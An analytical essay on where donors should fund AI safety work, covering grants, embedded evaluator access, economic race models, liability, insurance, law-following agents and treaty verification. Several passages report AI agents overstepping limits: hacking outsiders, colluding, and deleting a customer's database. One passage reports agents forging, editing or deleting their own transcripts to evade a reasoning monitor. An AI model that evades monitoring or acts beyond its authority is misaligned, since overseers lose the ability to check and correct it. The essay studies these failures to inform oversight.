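UK AISI had promised a second round of applications for summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* later stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, so the change is not evidence that the first round disappointed anyone. It does show the risk for an economist or physicist who rearranges their research around a new funder. Few people will change fields for a single grant without some prospect of another.

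### Two more calls for proposals

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, falls somewhere between the two camps. It compares the development of frontier models to alchemy, since developers add data and computing power and hope that good properties will emerge. The foundation wants researchers to explain and forecast misalignment, develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and find ways to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with one another. Most of this requires experiments on models, but the agenda also relates misalignment to older problems in economics and law, such as employing someone who cannot be fully observed or writing a contract without being able to foresee every case.

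It accepts ideas from those disciplines but not their usual work. Policy, governance, and filters and similar safeguards around a model are out of scope. Applicants whose projects are purely about interpretability have to apply to a separate programme. According to Granted AI, an aggregator of grant notices, the awards come in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more. The larger awards could support a whole research group for up to three years.

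In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org in a funding call of up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but agents that are safe alone may still collude or set off a chain of failures together. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) calls for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents already in use. Greenblatt described much the same gap after the Hugging Face breach, when he had to investigate agents that had worked together.

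Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes among its selection criteria whether a market or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Every donor to technical research could usefully apply the same criterion. For-profit companies may take part in projects but cannot lead them. Each project can receive up to $1 million, and the money would cover ten projects if all received the maximum.

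### Access to frontier models

Outsiders can do little of the frontier work unless a company gives them access. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. Before 2026, companies mostly invited outsiders to test finished models, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That summer, two outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI's systems found flaws in its monitoring, which the company says it has patched (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

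In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of a model's design. If METR finds the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. No other evaluator has terms this good. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

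Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." His firm sells security services, but he is right about the numbers, since six people cannot read what several thousand produce. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

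OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms OpenAI announced in November are more restrictive. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. METR and Goodfire also have agreements. In response to criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen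 them over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Goodfire's position is the most awkward. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the two companies have also discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. If Goodfire hopes to be bought, it has a reason to soften any criticism of OpenAI.

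Although donors cannot buy access, they can fund the people who use it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic's rule on financial independence covers its evaluators too, so somebody else has to pay the salaries. This is perhaps the technical work inside AI companies that most clearly needs outside money, because it loses much of its value if the company pays.

### Methods that companies had but did not use

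The most damaging objection to the technical case is that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, as the Singapore Consensus concedes. For example, OpenAI reported that, in the Hugging Face breach, the monitoring system it now uses would have caught the agents and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry points out that the system was not running at the time. It reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and turning it on required no new discovery about neural networks.

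Anthropic made a similar argument about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the cause was misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, but later retreated from that letter. Amodei believes more generally that developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

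These examples show that better practice would have prevented a good deal of harm, but they are a poor basis for predicting the next few years. The monitor depends on what the agents write, and METR found that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. They had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. All the forgeries it found were small, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. If models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, as Lindsey's team fears, a monitor that would have worked in July 2026 may fail on later models. A misconfiguration also doesn't explain why an agent attacked someone when it was able to.

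The case for putting technical research first is strongest for future models and weakest for the harms that today's models are causing. OpenAI employed plenty of people who could have turned the monitor on, and another research grant would not have made them do it. A donor who wants companies to use the methods they already have needs to know why those methods go unused.

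## The case for economics

Economists can already explain why companies leave good safety methods unused. A company keeps the savings from skipping a precaution, while much of the harm falls on others as an externality, as in the PocketOS incident. The mismatch is far larger for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

This argument applies only to some safety work. Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent failures that customers notice, such as a model inventing facts or deleting their files, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. Economists would expect companies to spend too little on two other kinds of safety work, and competition makes both problems worse. One is preventing harms that mostly hit people who aren't their customers, such as an engineered pandemic. The other is research that rivals can copy for free, since the company that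 pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are competing to build a very advanced AI system, which is worth $100 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can be careful or cut corners. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it works faster and wins 80% of the time. A careful winner does no harm, but a winner that cut corners has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. The table shows how much a firm gains on average.

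| | Its rival is careful | Its rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is careful | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| The firm cuts corners | $56 billion | $35 billion |

A firm does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival, for example, it has an 80% chance of winning and then a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, so it expects $56 billion instead of the $50 billion it would expect by being careful too. Both firms therefore cut corners and expect $35 billion each, although each would expect $50 billion if neither did. Everyone else also faces a 30% chance of disaster, but the firms' calculations don't include that harm.

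The numbers are only an illustration, but the best-known model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), works in much the same way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a model in which safety slows a firm down and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Each firm can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

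An inspector could end the race in the table by fining firms that cut corners. If the fine were more than $15 billion, each firm would make more money by being careful, whatever its rival did. A fine between $6 billion and $15 billion would work only if each firm expected the other to be careful. The inspector has to impose the fine before any disaster, since a firm with nothing left cannot pay.

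Better technology could end the race too. Suppose researchers made the precautions so much quicker that a careful firm won 40% of the time against a rival that cut corners, up from 20%. Against a careful rival, a firm would then make $50 billion by being careful and $42 billion by cutting corners. Against a careless rival, it would make $40 billion by being careful and $35 billion by cutting corners. Both firms would therefore be careful without any fine. The economists' argument thus also supports technical research that makes known safety methods quicker to use.

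### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could be why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about.

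Their model also complicates proposals to restrict computing power. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. When there are few firms, it also makes the resulting AI safer, because the firms can do more safety work. A government that limited chips in such a market could delay AI but make it more dangerous.

Other models give different answers about how the number of firms affects safety. In Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) finds that firms may rush a product out, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In *To regulate or not* (2019), firms that ignore safety are bound to win if the race is short. That model is theoretical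 because data on the real race was hard to get, and the lack of data is still a problem. A regulator deciding whether to let two AI companies merge could find a credible model to support either decision.

The effect of a rule that binds every company is less controversial. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on their capability research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce that probability to about 4%. Requiring all three to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would reduce it only to 54%. If a single company slows down, its rivals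 also slow down, but not as much.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's only results are the effects of the rules. The model still gives a reason to doubt the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

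### What it is worth paying to avoid a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much a country should spend on the problem. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, Jones explains, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones estimates that the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

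The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but real spending would remove only part of it. Jones therefore built a fuller model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year.

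Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, mainly because a person's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption in the model, so even a small reduction in risk is worth a lot. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

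But the model's answers look too high even on its own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. According to Jones's results, that spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The formula appears to count the cost of one year's spending against the benefit of all ten. Correcting this would reduce the optimal spending to zero in the baseline and in many of the random runs, so the finding that most scenarios justify 1% of GDP is not reliable.

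Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem, and it gives a useful test for any budget. For about 340 million Americans, removing a 1% risk is worth $34 trillion. Spending 1% of GDP means more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones. Over ten years that is about $3.1 trillion, so the spending would have to remove around 9% of that risk to be worthwhile. A budget of $1 billion, which is more than all the individual grants in the table of events since 2005, would have to remove only one part in 34,000.

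The smaller budget is also much easier to justify if the risk estimate is too high. If the true risk is 0.1%, the $3.1 trillion programme has to remove an implausible nine-tenths or so of it to justify its cost, while $1 billion has to remove only one part in 3,400. Many AI researchers think the risk is far higher than 1%. In a survey that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The calculation is therefore a strong argument for spending several times more than donors do now, but a weak one for spending 1% of GDP.

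It also doesn't show what the money should be spent on. Much of the Covid figure was lost output, and a country that slowed AI development would lose output too. In any case, a field with roughly 1,100 full-time workers could not spend $310 billion a year on research.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

Safety research needs computing power as well as money. An AI company uses its computing power to serve customers, to make models more capable and to make them safer, so extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out which use to take it from. In the baseline, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The takeoff again lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. A regulator tries to reduce that probability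 without depriving customers of more than about two months' worth of service.

If the chips for safety research are taken from customers, they get less service during the takeoff, but every new capability still arrives on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up after the takeoff.

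How much this second delay matters depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5% of the company's computing power after the takeoff. If customers could use more than that, the extra computing power for safety should come from them. If they could use less, some should come from capability research too.

When customers pay, the best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% by the halfway point. Early research is better because the knowledge protects people at every later step, and because the company has fewer chips then and its models are less useful to customers. This schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while a constant safety share of about 15% lowers it to 58% with the same budget.

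These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety research works well, because Gan set the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the danger continues, the constant share leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

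The threshold also drops to 43% or rises to 240% depending on how quickly additional service loses value to customers. A threshold above 100% means that capability research should contribute in every case. The result reverses if capability research uses more than 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its share may be that high, since at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%. The model still shows which numbers a regulator would need, and companies could publish several of them now.

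### Promises to spend more

In 2023, OpenAI promised its team working on superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*) that it never received anything close to this. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had been "struggling for compute".

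Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would soon have shrunk, because the 20% referred to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the takeoff, that amount would have been 5% of the total a year later.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's figure for one week in 2026 is far lower, at 6% of research computing, although budgets also include salaries. In Gan's baseline, capability and safety research together use 55% of all computing power. A third of that would be about 18% of all computing power, slightly above the constant safety share of about 15%.

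A promise to spend a fixed share on safety research is hard to check, because some of that research also makes models more capable and a company can relabel existing work to meet its target. In the two-firm race, a promise that nobody can check changes none of the amounts in the table, so a rival has no reason to believe it. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a credible commitment by one company can lead its competitors to slow down. To be credible, OpenAI's promise would have needed at least a clear definition, a timetable, an outside auditor and a penalty for breaking it.

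### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economics can also help explain why an AI system misbehaves when its developer has tried to prevent it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a contract. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract looks complete, but neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. No contract can cover every situation, because people can't foresee them all, writing more clauses takes time, and a court can't verify everything that matters.

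The same is true of a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are normal and largely unavoidable, so developers should expect them and design systems to cope with them. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A human contractor would probably have understood that deleting PocketOS's database was forbidden even if the contract didn't say so. The two researchers want AI systems that can fill in such unwritten terms.

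The analogy with employment has limits. An employee has personal aims, and the employer uses pay to align them with its own. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle there is nothing to bargain over. But if the goal in the reward function differs from what the designer wanted, the system may work against the designer, and the economics of conflicting interests becomes relevant again. Employment also has no counterpart to the memory design that Bergemann and Morris are studying.

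So far the idea has helped explain failures more than prevent them. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the specific implications of incomplete contracts for language models as underexplored.

### What economists have left unstudied

Jones's paper is also a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. The earlier economic research he reviews is largely about growth and jobs, and he notes that much of the work on existential risk comes from outside economics. In his conclusion, he calls the side effects of AI companies' decisions "huge externalities" but leaves open what governments should do about them. He raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. Gan's model contains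 no prices, so it does not settle this question.

The most important missing number is how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Jones and Gan both had to assume a value for it, and their answers depend heavily on that value. Economists cannot work it out alone, but they could help technical researchers measure parts of it. For example, an economist could estimate the cost of OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against scheming, including any delay to the product, and compare it with the cost of using a monitor to catch the same covert actions. A donor could then compare two ways of preventing the same behaviour, even if nobody knows how much either reduces the risk of extinction.

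Economists could also study how real companies behave under competition. If the race models are right, a company will shorten its safety tests after a rival releases a strong model. Release dates are public, and companies or their evaluators could supply the testing times. Such a study might show whether competition or poor management is the more likely reason that OpenAI's monitor was not running before the Hugging Face breach. A fine would help if the cause was competition, but if it was poor management, the company might need a different safety procedure more than a stronger incentive.

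This research would be cheap, since it needs economists and company records but hardly any computing power. A donor would learn more from it than from another theoretical race model, because the existing models already disagree and only data can show which fits. The records are difficult to get, because companies have little reason to hand them over unless a law or contract requires it.

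## The case for law and political science

The case for funding law and political science is that a safety method protects nobody until a company uses it. Companies seldom hand over safety records, or run a monitor that slows down a product, unless someone can make them. Lawyers and political scientists can work out who must act, who checks that they have, and who is liable if they haven't. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, a law could have required OpenAI to turn on its monitor and given an inspector the right to check.

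The argument is strongest for harms with known precautions, where the main question is what happens to a company that skips them.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him. The bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and others in a California state court. About three weeks later, the representative of Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the later case, arguing that it duplicated the earlier one. The judge refused in April 2026, partly because a chatbot might have caused one of the deaths without causing the other. His ruling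 did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

An estate suing OpenAI for negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, took too little care, and thereby caused the death. Under one common test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes is disputed, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a system for detecting delusional users would cost $20 million a year and prevent three deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the system would prevent $30 million in losses, so leaving it out would be careless. The real numbers are much harder to find, because a researcher would have to run similar conversations many times with and without the precaution. This is especially hard for the many lawsuits that concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026.

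Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts adopted this rule in the mid-twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove what a manufacturer had done wrong. AI's complexity creates the same difficulty. But the rule covers products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. Whether ChatGPT is a product is one of several unsettled questions in twelve coordinated cases against OpenAI in California, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In an earlier case against Character Technologies, the court treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint was about its design.

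A New Jersey bill would settle the question by declaring chatbots to be products. It would also give providers a duty to prevent injury "to a user", according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). In a case like this, that duty would protect the son but apparently not the mother. The bill had passed neither house by November 2026.

Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. Soelberg had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, so OpenAI could argue that he might have acted the same way without ChatGPT. Against Adams's estate, it could also argue that Soelberg's crime broke the chain of causation between the chatbot's output and her death. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a related argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling the court that chatbots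 are not liable when criminals use factual information. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, would be surprised if these lawsuits transformed the industry as the tobacco settlements did.

Free speech protections may also limit what victims can recover. In 1988 two people ate poisonous mushrooms that a reference book had described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A US appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free speech group FIRE, cites this case to warn that broad liability would lead developers to withhold useful advice, such as which chemicals can safely clean a bathroom. FIRE accepts that an AI companion or agent may deserve less protection than a book. The mushroom case applies poorly to the claims about Adams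 and Soelberg, which concern a design that allegedly encouraged a user's delusions over many conversations.

### What insurance adds

Even a successful lawsuit is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Insurance can cover the damages, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to inspect its customer first. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that insurers often simulate an AI system's errors before they agree to cover it. They can also insist on safeguards.

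A company may take less care once an insurer covers its losses, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. He expects little improvement for accidents involving a company's own products, because customers already punish companies for those. He thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund the research.

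Insurance is also hardest to buy for catastrophes. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is the value of five lives at $10 million each. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

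Smaller harms are becoming harder to insure too. One standard clause removes coverage for bodily injury caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. A company with this clause in its policy could be uninsured if a chatbot on its website contributed to a death. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

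Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each company would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to monitor the other companies. But the members might agree to set lax standards for themselves, so someone outside the industry would still have to set the minimum cover and check the inspections.

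Badly designed insurance can encourage executives to hide problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives for a safety issue that staff had reported internally. This might frighten executives into fixing the issue, but it would also give them a reason to keep it out of the records.

### AI agents that obey the law

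Liability deters people only if they expect to be caught and made to pay. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a more direct approach, in which developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that helps and they are likely to get away with it.

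O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in government. Officials can refuse illegal orders, and an abuse of power usually needs many of them to cooperate. A government staffed by AI henchmen would face no such resistance. Suing afterwards is a weak safeguard because immunity rules often protect the state and its employees.

Existing law places its duties on people. According to Techdirt, a US appeals court indicated in August 2026 that when an AI agent enters a computer system, the federal hacking law treats a person as the one who gained access. It can be hard to tell which person. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. A developer could also train an agent, without any such legal change, to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place.

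Someone has to choose which laws AI agents must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues would start with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules about injuring others, since an agent that had to obey every minor regulation might be useless. Choosing which country's laws apply is harder. If a German asks an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to collect information about a Brazilian, four countries' laws could apply. It is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them.

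Someone also has to interpret the rules. An agent that relied on its own legal judgement might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the US government never come before a court. The prediction would also have to exclude improper influences, or the agent might conclude that an action was legal because it could bribe the judge. If every agent followed the latest ruling, a single judge could change all their behaviour at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges.

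The most serious problem affects the use that O'Keefe and colleagues consider the strongest case, AI agents in government. A US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If AI agents had to accept those interpretations, they would be a poor defence against a president who wanted to break the law. If the agents could reject them, they might violate the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept the president's interpretations.

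Researchers have begun to measure how well agents obey the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) gives agents harmless-looking requests that they can carry out legally or illegally under EU law, and compares each action with a list of legal requirements. It also tests whether showing agents the relevant law helps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of obeying US copyright law. Telling agents to obey the law is therefore unlikely to be enough, much as PocketOS's written safety rules were not enough.

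### Reading rules as lawyers do

Developers already write long documents about how their models should behave, and these have the same gaps as statutes and incomplete contracts. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawyers' methods for filling such gaps could help even when the rule is not a law.

One of their examples is a model instructed to "respect privacy". A user asks it to use public information to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. The instruction's literal wording might not forbid this, since the information is already public. A lawyer would compare the request with similar past cases and ask what the instruction was for. If its purpose is to stop people being exposed against their will, the model should refuse, because putting the scattered facts together would expose them. Developers could train models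 on examples of this reasoning and then test whether the models apply it to new cases.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested two ways of applying legal methods to the rules that AI models follow. One gave models instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. The other repeatedly rewrote ambiguous rules so that models would apply them more consistently, as a government agency might clarify a regulation. Both showed some promise, though a model can apply a bad rule consistently. Judges also disagree about how much weight to give a law's wording versus its purpose, so the developer's choice of interpretive method could decide the outcome.

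Kolt and colleagues also borrow from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee has only the authority the employer gives, and must sometimes ask for clarification before acting. A similar rule would have required the PocketOS agent to ask before deleting a storage volume with a token meant for web domains. This rule is specific enough to test, unlike a general instruction to be careful.

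They present legal alignment as a minimum standard. Plenty of harmful behaviour is legal, and some laws are unjust.

### Agreements between rivals

No country's courts can stop a race between countries. Governments could agree to limit the training of very capable models, but each would need a way to tell whether the others were cheating.

Computer chips are the most promising thing to inspect. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI chips are easy to detect and count, and that few companies make them. If the limit on a training run were 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would reach the limit in about three months, whereas 1,000 hidden chips would need nearly eight years. An inspector could therefore miss a small illegal data centre without much harm, as long as they found the large ones.

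Inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as count them. Developers could save copies of a model during training, and an inspector could repeat short stretches of the training to check that the declared program and data produce the next copy. Chips could also be designed to block unauthorised programs, much as an iPhone can block apps that Apple has not approved. These checks would have to work without revealing a rival's secrets, a problem familiar from nuclear arms control. The limit would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let a hidden data centre do more with the same chips.

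Political scientists can help decide how good the inspections have to be. If a forbidden training run takes three months, an annual inspection will find it too late. The other governments also need a response they are willing to carry out, or finding a violation will achieve little.

Rivals may find it easier to share safety research than to accept limits. In the two-firm race described earlier, a firm has no reason to give its rival a safety method, because it gets nothing if the rival wins, whether or not a disaster follows. But a country that loses the race still has a population to protect, so it benefits if its rival's systems are safer. The exception is research that would also make the rival's models more capable or encourage it to move faster. Tests for loss of control and tools for verifying agreements are therefore better candidates for sharing than new training methods. Staff of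 American and Chinese companies have worked together in Singapore on a list of research priorities, although agreeing on a list requires them to give up much less than sharing results would.

### Regulators and the tests they need

A regulator needs information, staff who understand it, the power to act on it and enough independence to use that power. Each current arrangement lacks at least one of these. METR's staff inside Anthropic have good information but no legal authority, while California has that authority but relies largely on what companies report.

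The history of insurance shows how regulators can fail even when they have a financial interest in safety. Trout describes insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Political scientists could study which conditions produced each result and apply the findings to public agencies. This work would be worth funding before governments create new agencies, because an agency's powers are hard to change later.

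Regulators also depend on computer science. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) describes technical research that could show where governments need to intervene, whether a proposed rule would work and how to enforce it. Many of these problems have since become practical. Laws in California and New York now refer to the risk that a frontier model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

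Nobody can yet measure that risk properly, since even OpenAI's tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave. Theft also depends on intent, and nobody has an accepted way to establish what an AI system intended. A company can therefore comply by describing its tests, however unreliable they are. Since 2024, researchers have built tests of legal compliance and evaluators have gained more access to companies. But Kolt and colleagues found that prominent US and EU rules do not require developers to test whether their systems obey the law. Lawyers drafting such a requirement would benefit from first asking technical researchers what they can measure.

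### How many people do this work

There seems to be no public count of the lawyers and political scientists who work on these problems. McAleese's figure of 500 non-technical workers also includes advocates and many others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of one specialty. The workshop drew more than forty scholars, some of them computer scientists.

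AI law as a whole is not neglected. Kolt and colleagues think it has probably attracted more interest than internet law did in its early years. Clients will pay for plenty of legal work on copyright and privacy lawsuits without help from donors, but few will pay someone to work out how an AI agent should interpret a constitution or how a rival government could inspect a data centre.

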